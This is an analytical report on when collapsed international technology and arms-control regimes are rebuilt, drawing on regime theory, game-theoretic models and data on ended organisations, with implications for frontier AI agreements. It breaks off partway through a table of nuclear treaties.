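# When collapsed international technology regimes get rebuilt, and whether frontier AI fits the pattern

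## What counts as the collapse of an international regime, and what counts as rebuilding it?

States make agreements to limit weapons, phase out harmful chemicals, divide fish stocks and control the export of sensitive technology, and they sometimes abandon them. International relations scholars use the term international regime for the rules, procedures and shared expectations by which states govern such an issue, with or without a treaty or an organisation. A common claim is that cooperation tends to return after a regime breaks down. If so, losing an agreement is usually a damaging but temporary interruption, but otherwise the loss may be close to permanent. The difference matters a great deal to anyone drafting limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

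### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) makes the fullest scholarly case that collapsed regimes get rebuilt. It followed 26 major international organisations past termination and found that functions, staff or property had passed to another institution in 21 cases. It argues that organisations often end because members find them gridlocked or out of date, while the demand for cooperation survives. An older argument from the neoliberal school offers less direct support. As *Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) describes it, this school treats a regime as an investment that states cannot easily recover and so hesitate to put at risk. That explains why regimes last, but not why they would come back after a collapse.

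New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In *Arms Control After New START*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Peters (2026) calls arms control "comatose" but expects it to revive, perhaps in 2040 or later. He thinks this would happen if the United States built enough weapons to bring China into negotiations, or if China decided that more warheads would no longer make it safer. The Pakistani think tank CISS sees a pattern in which arms control returns after periods of fear. In its view, the nuclear scare around NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise helped to produce START I, the first strategic arms reduction treaty.

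Doubts about whether regimes last go back at least to Susan Strange, who thought they were "only too easily upset" whenever bargaining power or perceived interests shift. A former supporter of New START argues in Just Security that arms control succeeded because the strategic environment allowed it, and that it never changed the underlying rivalry. Linton Brooks forecast in *The End of Arms Control?* (2020) that New START would probably expire without a replacement, and it did.

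Peters and the Just Security writer agree more than they appear to. Both think treaties follow from the strategic situation, but they would disagree about whether the right situation is likely to recur. Peters's forecast that arms control "will return when the time is right" has no deadline, so an arms race still running in 2045 would not refute it. Testing the forecast requires defining in advance what counts as a return and recording how long it took.

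There is a similar argument in AI governance. Singer (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, grants that earlier American and Chinese dialogues on AI failed but thinks the next could go differently. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay in China Focus, concedes that cooperation on policy has collapsed but is hopeful about the research ties that have survived. On the other side, Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that a freeze on AI development fails as soon as one party suspects another of defecting. Out of a similar concern that one withdrawal would set off others, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,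 requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips during a 12-month notice period.

The most precise reason to doubt that a collapsed pause could be rebuilt comes from a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that pause capability research while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. That leaves less time to detect the work, so deterrence requires more monitoring, and in Gan's worked example the cost of that monitoring exceeds the gains from cooperating in month 18.9. The model gives a reason why a pause might break down, but it leaves open whether the two countries would later agree to another, because Gan assumes for simplicity that a country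 that starts to advance stays committed until the game ends.

### Regime, treaty and organisation

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions, and procedures are the usual ways of making collective choices. For New START, these could be the belief that an unlimited arms race leaves both sides worse off, a norm of mutual restraint, a cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, and regular channels for settling complaints.

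A treaty is a text that may carry such rules. An organisation, as *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) defines it, must have a written charter, at least three member states and its own staff. Rules, treaties and organisations can each exist without the others. Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, and Albertson (2026), for the Atlantic Council, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from then until it expired. Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after expiry, but President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Had he accepted, the two countries would have had a rule without a treaty.

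Krasner also separates three kinds of change. When states alter the rules but keep the principles and norms, the regime has changed internally. When they abandon the principles and norms, the regime itself has changed or disappeared. When practice drifts away from the rules, the regime has weakened. These distinctions are useful, but Krasner acknowledges that they are hard to apply, because whether a norm has disappeared depends on how states interpret one another's conduct as well as on the conduct itself. Under Krasner's definitions, one could read the whole series of Soviet, Russian and American missile treaties as a single regime with changing rules, in which case nothing collapsed for decades and there was nothing to rebuild.

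Testing the claim requires a definition of collapse that is easier to observe. In this report, a regime collapses when its main rules stop binding the states that matter most. This is narrower than Krasner's idea of a regime's end. The drawback is that we will sometimes count a collapse and a recovery where Krasner might see one regime adjusting.

### How regimes end

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs how treaties end, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A treaty can end, or a party can leave it, under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of every party. A state can invoke changed circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke surveyed eight agreements on weapons and the environment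 and found that, apart from fixed durations, none lists conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may withdraw, often by citing "extraordinary events" that threaten its "supreme interests".

In practice the main rules stop binding in several ways:

- Withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, in 2002.
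- Expiry without renewal. New START ran out on 5 February 2026.
- Open breach. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it too would stop observing the treaty.
- A court ruling. In 2015 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, an arrangement for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States.
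- Disuse. Germany left four river commissions on 14 November 1936, and those for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, although nobody formally dissolved them.

The fourth commission, for the Rhine, still operates, so a withdrawal is not always a collapse. It is a collapse if the departing state was pivotal, meaning that its refusal alone would make the agreement pointless. In a treaty between two rivals, each is pivotal. North Korea was not pivotal to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which it left in 2003, because the treaty still binds the other parties, many of which do not recognise the departure.

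A regime does not collapse when its members agree to replace it, either. When the World Trade Organization took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the new agreement incorporated the old rules, which never stopped binding the main trading states.

### Deciding whether a regime came back

A collapsed regime counts as rebuilt if limits or rules on the same conduct again bind the pivotal states, whether they return to the old agreement or sign a new one.

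| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | A breach or threatened exit ended while the agreement stayed in force, so no collapse occurred | North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and reversed the decision before the notice ran out |
| Rebuilt | The pivotal states again accepted limits on the same conduct | Russia and the United States signed New START in 2010, after START I had expired |
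| Partly rebuilt | A successor exists but is narrower or weaker, or lacks a state that mattered | The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 followed the Western Cold War export-control committee, CoCom, without its members' veto over one another's sales |
| Not rebuilt | No successor limits the same conduct | No treaty has limited American and Russian missile defences since the ABM Treaty ended |

A regime is fully rebuilt only if its replacement covers the same conduct. Albertson wants a new treaty between the United States and Russia that focuses on inspections and information sharing, without numerical limits. That might be a good treaty, but the regime would be only partly rebuilt, because New START capped warheads and its successor would not.

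The gap is the time between a regime's collapse and the signing of its successor, so its length depends on which date counts as the collapse. New START collapsed in February 2023 if inspections were its main rule, but not until 2026 if the warhead cap was, because Russia went on observing the cap. The cap is the better choice because inspections existed to check it, so in Krasner's terms the regime weakened between 2023 and 2026. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome effectively stopped work in 1939, and its members dissolved it in 1946. The constitution of its successor, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, dates from 1945, so the gap is about six years if counted from the end of the institute's work, but there is no gap if counted from its dissolution.

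### Two ways to miscount

Research on past international cooperation favours survivors. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that scholars have "systematically favoured the study of the living over the dead", and cites the large literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War, which contains few comparisons with alliances that dissolved. In *International Nonregimes* (2007), Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues similarly criticise research on how regimes form because it "has no control groups". They point out that many studies credit expert networks with bringing about environmental treaties, yet such networks were also active on coral reefs, where states have never opened negotiations. Someone who looked only at the successes could mistake a factor that is present nearly everywhere for a cause.

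Writers on AI risk making the same error. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the institutions that AI governance scholars propose as models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the physics laboratory CERN. All of these still exist, so although they may be sound models for a new institution, we can learn little from them about what states do after one fails. Finke's survey is more useful on that question because it includes the ABM Treaty and New START.

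Counting every recent collapse as permanent would understate how often cooperation returns. New START, for example, ended only ten months ago, so "not rebuilt" can only mean "not yet". Reporting the length of the gap alongside each verdict, and giving more weight to absences that have lasted for decades, would correct for this.

A loose definition of "successor" causes a different mistake. Dijkstra and colleagues score continuity on six points, three for functions, structure and legal references and three for property, staff and a full transfer of assets. The scale suits their question of what becomes of organisations, but it suits the claim about collapsed limits less well, because an institution can earn points by inheriting a library. UNESCO took over the functions of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics and received a couple of boxes of archives. The World Trade Organization,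 which replaced the GATT in the 1990s, scores full marks, although cooperation on trade had never stopped. Simpler labels are also inconsistent, since one of two leading datasets codes the League of Nations as replaced by the United Nations and the other codes it as dead. A regime that restrains conduct is rebuilt only if the restraint is back, so a successor with the same subject, the same city or some of the same officials is not enough.

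### Which cases to compare

The comparison therefore has to include failures, and Dimitrov and colleagues offer a sensible rule for choosing them. The absence of a regime is informative if states could have gained jointly from one and at least one other condition favoured it, such as public pressure or the backing of a dominant power. By contrast, we learn little from the lack of a treaty on street litter. Most collapsed regimes pass this test, since their members once thought an agreement worth having.

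Most of the cases concern technology: nuclear weapons, warships, poison gas, air war, export controls, ozone-depleting chemicals, and the internet and data. Some regimes came back, some came back in a weaker form, and some have had no successor. The cases are not a random sample, so the share that came back does not estimate how often collapsed regimes return in general. They can be used to check whether a condition present where cooperation returned was missing where it did not.

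Fisheries are the exception, since a fish stock is a shared resource and not a technology. They are included because states have repeatedly let fishing agreements break down and then renegotiated them, often with the same neighbours and over the same stock. This repetition, which is rare in arms control, makes it easier to see what had changed by the time the parties signed again.

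## Why would states cooperate again after a breakdown?

When an agreement collapses, the problem it addressed usually remains. Two rivals still pay for weapons that each would give up if the other did, and neighbours still fish the same stock. The American political scientist Robert Keohane made the best-known argument that such states will still want an agreement. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he asked how cooperation among the rich market economies could continue as the United States, which had led the building of their post-war institutions, lost its dominance.

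### Why states want regimes

Keohane assumes that governments are rational and selfish, as do realists, the scholars who explain world politics mainly through power. He starts from a result by the economist Ronald Coase, which he illustrates with a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. If the laundry pays the factory a sum in between, both gain without government intervention. But this works only if the law is clear about who is liable, both sides are fully informed, and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane inverts the result by arguing that world politics meets none of these conditions, so states miss deals that would benefit all of them.

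Regimes can make cooperation easier by giving governments standing rules and a place to meet, so they need not negotiate everything afresh. They also group related issues together, which makes it easier to trade a concession on one for a concession on another. Most importantly, they provide information about which governments keep their promises. Keohane compares states to used-car buyers, who cannot tell good cars from bad and so offer too little for the good ones. A government that cannot judge whether its partner will comply may turn down a treaty that would have benefited both.

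States have these needs whether or not a particular treaty is in force, so demand for a regime can last longer than any one agreement. Old regimes may also make new ones easier to build, because some mutual confidence remains between the states.

Keohane thinks regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and that they tend to "evolve rather than to die". He borrows the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among large firms, in which a group can settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation. Moving a group from low to high takes much better conditions than keeping it high. If the same is true of states, restoring the conditions in which an old agreement survived may not be enough to restore the agreement. Keohane also concedes that states do not always create institutions that would benefit them.

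### How patient the states must be

The prisoner's dilemma makes the problem more precise. In each round, two states choose whether to cooperate, for example by keeping to a weapons limit, or to defect by breaking it. There are four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a state that defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each state if both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each state if both defect.
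- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a state that cooperates while the other defects.

Suppose two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T and the other gets S. T is larger than R, R than P, and P than S; for example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the states face this choice only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

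Playing repeatedly changes this, because a state that cheats now can lose cooperation later. How much that loss matters depends on δ (delta), the value today of one unit of payoff a round from now. If δ = 0.9, a state values 10 units next round as much as 9 now. We can think of a round as the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond.

Suppose that each state cooperates until the other cheats and then defects for ever. Cooperating is worth R in every round, or R/(1−δ) in total. Cheating is worth T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

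δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

Under that rule, states never rebuild a collapsed agreement. If both states instead defect for two rounds and then resume cooperating, a state that cheats gains T − R = 2 immediately and loses R − P = 2 in each of the next two rounds. Cooperation therefore holds only if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. States must be more patient than under permanent defection because a state that cheats has less to lose.

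Cooperation is harder to sustain if each round carries a chance q that one side wins for good, perhaps by gaining a decisive military lead. The game then continues with probability 1 − q, so a state's effective patience falls from δ to δ(1 − q). If δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, effective patience is 0.45, and cooperation fails under both rules. This calculation assumes that cheating does not improve a state's odds of winning. If it does, cooperation is even harder. Whether frontier AI creates a chance of permanent victory depends on how fast it advances.

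| Response to cheating | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Largest q it can survive if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect for one round, then resume | None below 1 | None |
| Defect for two rounds, then resume | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Defect for three rounds, then resume | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Defect for ever | 0.50 | 0.44 |

When q is between 0.31 and 0.44, an agreement survives if both states expect a breach to end it for good, but fails if they expect cooperation to resume after two rounds. So a general belief that cooperation returns after breakdowns could make breakdowns more likely. It is also hard to keep states from holding that belief, because once cheating has happened, both would gain by skipping the punishment.

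The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs, although Keohane's own illustration, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, gives the same ones. A more serious limitation is that permanent defection is also stable, however patient the states are, so the game can show when a return to cooperation is possible but not whether it will happen. If a state left because it now prefers having no limits, its payoff from mutual defection (P) has risen above its payoff from mutual cooperation (R), and being patient will not make it return.

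### Why the gap can be long

The prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, but treaties can take many forms, and states disagree about which they want. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation in two stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. The bargaining is a war of attrition, in which each side goes without the benefits of an agreement and hopes the other will give in. Fearon notes that once a harmful breakdown has begun, renegotiating has the same structure as bargaining over a new agreement, so the model also applies to the period after a collapse.

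In the enforcement stage, patience helps, as it did above. In the bargaining stage it hurts. A state that cares about the distant future has more to gain from winning the better deal, and loses less by waiting for it. If neither side gives way at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are what the two deals are worth to state 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and state 1 prefers the deal worth x. State 2 gets the remaining 1 − x or 1 − y. For each year without agreement, state 1 loses c₁ and state 2 loses c₂. Both states discount the future at a yearly rate r, so a lower r means they are more patient.

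In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate r is 10 per cent. The average wait is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. The average wait rises to five years if r falls to 2 per cent, or if r stays at 10 per cent and each state's cost falls to 1. The wait can be longer when neither state knows how much the delay is costing the other. In a version of the model where each cost lies between 1 and 2, it averages about 11 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

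Some historical evidence supports this. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as a clear case of holding out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire.

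It is less clear how far to trust the claim about patience, because it depends on there being only two possible deals. If states can split the difference, they agree at once in some bargaining models but only after long delays in others. Fearon also says governments' discount rates are hard to measure, and offers only broad comparisons as a test. It is safer to expect long gaps where states lose little by having no agreement, or where the exact terms matter a lot.

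The number of states also matters. Many fisheries involve larger groups, whose members must agree on how to share the gain as well. In such a group, a state that holds out risks the others settling without it. Two nuclear rivals do not face that pressure, because neither can be left out. Their old treaty might help them reach a new agreement sooner. Fearon suggests that past bargains within a regime give negotiators obvious points to settle on, and the terms of a collapsed treaty could presumably do the same.

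### When inspection is the obstacle

Even if states are patient and agree on terms, they may be unable to check compliance safely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that might arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. Monitoring must be good enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the rival would do better to attack or to build up its own forces. No deal is possible if the rival needs more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

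In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would remove the cheat's head start, so the rival would be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma above partly because a cheat always gains for one round before the rival can respond.

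Iraq is an extreme example of this problem. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived and to the security office that both guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

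The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements when they could check compliance without revealing too much to each other. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missiles without entering the other country. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. Later talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles.

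A collapse therefore does not by itself make a new agreement easier to verify. According to Coe and Vaynman, better sensors, a third-party monitor that both sides trust, and more open societies would make verification easier. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that technologies with civilian uses are harder cases because states want to limit the weapon without losing the civilian benefits. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also open the way to arms control.

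Scholars disagree about how much of the rarity of arms control this explains. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how often inspection was the obstacle to a deal. Fearon accepts that verification was a real difficulty in the 1950s, but thinks American confidence in winning the race was a larger one. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still want to get it as cheaply as possible, through a deal. But the weaker side would have to accept its inferiority in writing, and whether it would agree to that is the same bargaining problem.

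### The realist reply

Realists doubt that a general demand for cooperation explains much. Keohane quotes the realist Hans Morgenthau, who held that when national and international aims conflict, "the national interest wins out over the international objective". A paper from the American think tank NIPP (2026), citing Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards*, dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that US leaders favoured arms control when they thought it would give them an advantage. One of its examples is President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan for mutual aerial photography, which offered the United States a large intelligence gain because the Soviet Union depended more on secrecy.

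In *Theories of International Regimes* (1987), Haggard and Simmons reviewed a decade of research and found that little of it had tested whether regimes have an independent influence on states. They saw what Keohane considered a post-war oil regime as a few dominant companies, national regulations, and American power. They think American power is enough to explain how the Suez crisis of 1956 ended.

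Keohane accepts much of this, including that the strongest states' preferences count most when a regime forms. But he argued in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) that theories based on a dominant power describe only the supply of regimes, and cannot explain why regimes change later than the balance of power does. His main evidence is the trade and monetary organisations that outlived American dominance. This is a good reply to the claim that regimes merely reflect power, but it concerns regimes that survived and whose members were mostly allies.

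If the realists are right, a successor to a collapsed regime should appear when a change in power or interests makes one useful to the strongest states, and its terms should reflect that change. If Keohane is right, cooperation could also return without any such change, and negotiators should reuse the old rules, inspection methods and contacts because that takes less effort than starting again. A successor that reuses the old rules on terms that suit the stronger side would fit both views.

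## How often do ended international organisations get a successor?

Between about a third and four-fifths of ended international organisations have had a successor, depending on which organisations a study includes and what it counts as a successor. Keohane argues that demand for cooperation outlives particular agreements. If he is right, states that end an organisation should often set up another to do its work, which political scientists can check using their lists of organisations founded since 1815.

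### Which organisations end

The standard list, the Correlates of War dataset, contains 534 organisations. It records one as ended if another body replaces or absorbs it, if it drops below three members, if it loses its secretariat, or if ten years pass without a full meeting. By these rules 200 have ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni built a second list, the Dead-IGO dataset, which adds 36 organisations. It shows 216 endings among 561 organisations, or 39 per cent. (An earlier version had 218.)

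International organisations end most often around periods of upheaval. The rate was highest in the 1930s and 1940s, followed by the 1910s and the 1990s. Small and young organisations are the most likely to end, and the risk levels off only at around age 50. Security organisations and courts end most often, and technical bodies, such as those that set standards, end least often. A security organisation is more than twice as likely to end as a technical one.

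Security organisations also seem less likely to get a successor. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) estimate how each feature of an organisation changes its yearly risk of ending without being replaced or absorbed. Other things equal, their coefficients imply that a security organisation faces about 1.8 times the risk of an economic one, while a technical organisation faces a little under half the risk of an economic one. The risk for a security organisation is therefore nearly four times that for a technical one. The security estimate is imprecise, but the Dead-IGO data also show that security bodies tend to dissolve or fall into disuse, while technical bodies tend to merge or hand over to a successor.

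### Counting the successors

The simplest test of succession is legal. In the version of the Dead-IGO data with 218 endings, 61 organisations had a formal successor and 40 merged with or joined another body, together 46 per cent. Using the Correlates of War data, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 136 of 200 endings without a successor, which leaves roughly a third with one. Part of the difference comes from judgement, since the two datasets classify succession differently for one in five ended organisations.

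Dijkstra and colleagues think the legal test is too strict, because states often have reasons to avoid a formal succession. They may want different members, or may not want to take on the old body's debts and pensions. The study instead uses its six-point scale of inheritance, and only for major organisations, meaning those that had at least half of the world's states as members, strong institutions or at least 50 staff. Of 153 such bodies, 26 had ended. Other institutions fully replaced nine, took over parts of another 12 and inherited nothing from the remaining five.

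| Ended organisations | What counts as a successor | Share with one |
|---|---|---|
| All, Correlates of War data | Legal replacement or merger | About 32% (64 of 200) |
| All, Dead-IGO data | Legal replacement or merger | 46% (101 of 218) |
| Major only | Full replacement | 35% (9 of 26) |
| Major only | Full or partial replacement | 81% (21 of 26) |

Whether succession is the exception or the rule depends on how the 12 partial cases (46 per cent of the 26) are counted. These cases are not the same as "partly rebuilt" regimes, because the scale measures inheritance, not restraint. The Food and Agriculture Organization scores only two points out of six as heir to the institute in Rome, although its formal functions were very similar to the institute's and it belonged to a larger system.

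The 81 per cent figure is also probably close to the upper limit. Dijkstra and colleagues chose major organisations partly because these are the most likely to get a successor, since the end of a large body leaves a visible gap.

A bigger problem with using these figures as evidence that cooperation returns is that, in many cases, the successor came first. The United Nations Charter dates from 1945, and the League of Nations dissolved itself in 1946. The UN voted in 1949 to create its refugee agency, UNHCR, and the temporary International Refugee Organization closed in 1952. The Western European Union, a defence pact, dissolved in 2011, after the European Union had taken over its main tasks. Most of the nine full replacements were planned reorganisations among largely the same members, such as the merger of two European rocket and space research bodies into the European Space Agency. States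 ended these organisations because they had replacements for them. The League is closer to a real collapse, since its membership had fallen from 58 to 23 by the time it dissolved. The study does not separate collapses from reorganisations, so the success rate after a collapse could be well below 81 per cent.

Still, the refugee case is good evidence for Keohane's view, because demand produced a substantial successor even though the strongest state had resisted one. The United States had paid more than half of the old organisation's budget and did not want the UN to take on a large role. UNHCR started with a budget of $300,000, compared with about $156 million for its predecessor, and its first head insisted that it would not run camps or charter ships. But many refugees remained in Europe, and the agency soon had to take on operations of its own.

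The five organisations that left nothing behind fit the realist view at least as well. The Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, dissolved as the Soviet Union collapsed. Two others, a Central American research institute and a Commonwealth air transport council, each depended heavily on one dominant member. The fifth, the commission that ran the Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War, had an expiry date. Dijkstra and colleagues read these as cases where demand for cooperation had fallen. But when one state accounts for most of the demand, a fall in demand is hard to distinguish from that state's loss of power.

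### Organisations that exist only on paper

The political scientist Julia Gray uses the term "zombies" for organisations that still exist but do little. They complicate the statistics because a body can stop constraining its members years before any dataset records its end, and some bodies become active again. The Western European Union was largely dormant for most of the Cold War because NATO had made it redundant, but from the late 1980s its members used it to build a common European defence policy. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012.

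Revivals like these need no new treaty, so keeping an inactive organisation alive may make it easier to start cooperating again. But most organisations that are inactive for ten years never resume activity. A surviving secretariat is also of little use to a regime meant to limit conduct if members no longer follow the limits.

### After a member leaves

Many collapses begin when one state leaves, so it matters how often organisations survive a departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. According to the political science site Good Authority, states withdrew from only 90 organisations, 17 per cent of the total. About 90 per cent of threats to withdraw are not carried out.

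Withdrawal rarely leads to an organisation's end. Their 2024 article found that 13 per cent of withdrawals were followed, at any later date, by the organisation's death, and that only 7 per cent of deaths followed a withdrawal. An earlier working paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, put the first figure at 16 per cent. It also found that the risk of death tripled when a third of the members left, but the published article finds no significant effect from several members leaving.

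Two small organisations probably explain much of this change. The Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, lost Iran, Pakistan and Turkey in 1979, leaving Britain as its last member. The G3, a group of Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, became a bilateral arrangement when Venezuela left in 2006. Because the dataset requires at least three members, these departures ended both organisations by definition, and the 2024 article leaves them out. Excluding such cases is sensible for studying large bodies, but it removes the ones most relevant to arms control, since a treaty between two rivals always ends when one of them leaves.

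Which members leave an organisation matters more to its survival than how many leave. In the 2024 article, the departure of a founding member raises an organisation's risk of death in the following year about fivefold. The effect loses its statistical significance if withdrawals are dated from when they take effect instead of when states announce them. Some of these departures may also be symptoms of decline. Founders left the Warsaw Pact shortly before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War caused both events.

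Organisations usually survive the exit of an economically powerful state. Of the 51 that experienced one, only five later ended. Possible explanations are that the shock can prompt reform, or that the remaining members agree more easily once a dissatisfied power has gone. When the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, the agency lost a quarter of its budget and had to cut staff and restructure. The United States did not return, but Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, also finds that changes prompted by exits or threats of exit often strengthen the organisation. These findings don't show that losing a powerful member is good for an organisation. Powerful states choose when to leave, and they may be readier to do so when they expect the organisation to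 still be there if they change their minds.

States that leave international organisations often return. In the 2024 article, 40 per cent of withdrawals end in a return, and in the 2026 brief, which has later data, about half do. Among economically powerful states, 53 of 108 withdrawals ended in a return. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which ceased to exist, and rejoined six.

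| Organisation | US announced withdrawal | US returned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |

The median gap is 14 years. Some returns followed reforms, as at UNESCO, although the United States also wanted support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror". Others followed political change at home. South Africa left the Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, under pressure over apartheid, and rejoined in 1993 without any reform of the organisation. Returns do not always last. The United States left UNESCO again in 2018, came back in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December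 2026.

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful of these are formal intergovernmental organisations, of which the United States belongs to about 90. They expect that a later administration may rejoin some. That forecast is reasonable given past rates of rejoining, but it depends on the other members keeping the organisations going until then.

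### Why the rates transfer poorly to limits on technology

The datasets exclude agreements between two states and agreements without a secretariat, which leaves out most of the agreements at issue here. The ABM Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and New START therefore count as neither endings nor survivals.

An organisation also has buildings and staff that someone wants to keep. The League left the UN its headquarters in Geneva, and about 200 of its officials went to work there. Organisations with large secretariats are less likely to end, apparently because their staff can cope better with outside pressure. An arms limit may have neither buildings nor staff. Its inspectors work for national governments, which can reassign them the day after the treaty ends. It mainly leaves behind knowledge, such as how to count warheads or run an inspection, and that fades as people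 retire.

The work also differs. Farm statistics are still worth collecting if one large country stops taking part, and that country can rejoin later, but a limit on weapons loses its purpose once a pivotal state leaves. The closest equivalents in the withdrawal data are the commodity organisations, which tried to manage the price or supply of a raw material and needed the large producers to take part. They make up three of the five organisations that ended after a powerful state left. Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, which had ended by 1997. The International Tin Council failed in a similar way after the United States and Brazil declined to sign its renewed agreement in 1982, although new technology had already cut demand for tin. The International Coffee Organization, however, survived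 an American exit.

The four security bodies that Dijkstra and colleagues discuss are a better guide to technology regimes than the average for all 26 organisations, and they did worse. The UN took over parts of the League of Nations, and the European Union took over parts of the Western European Union. The Warsaw Pact and the Rhineland commission had no successor, and none of the four was fully replaced. Four organisations are too few to give a rate, and even these had staff and headquarters, unlike agreements that only limit what states can build.

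## Which nuclear agreements came back after a breakdown?

Between 1963 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, recovered from four breakdowns in nuclear arms control. The longest gap was just over five years. The last two rows of the table both cover the fourth breakdown.

| Breakdown | Successor | Gap in months | What the successor changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
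| Soviet Union ends the test moratorium, September 1961 | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 23 | Allowed underground tests | Partly rebuilt |
| Soviet Union leaves the missile talks, November 1983 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 49 | Banned missiles that no treaty had limited | No collapse, as there were no limits to lose |
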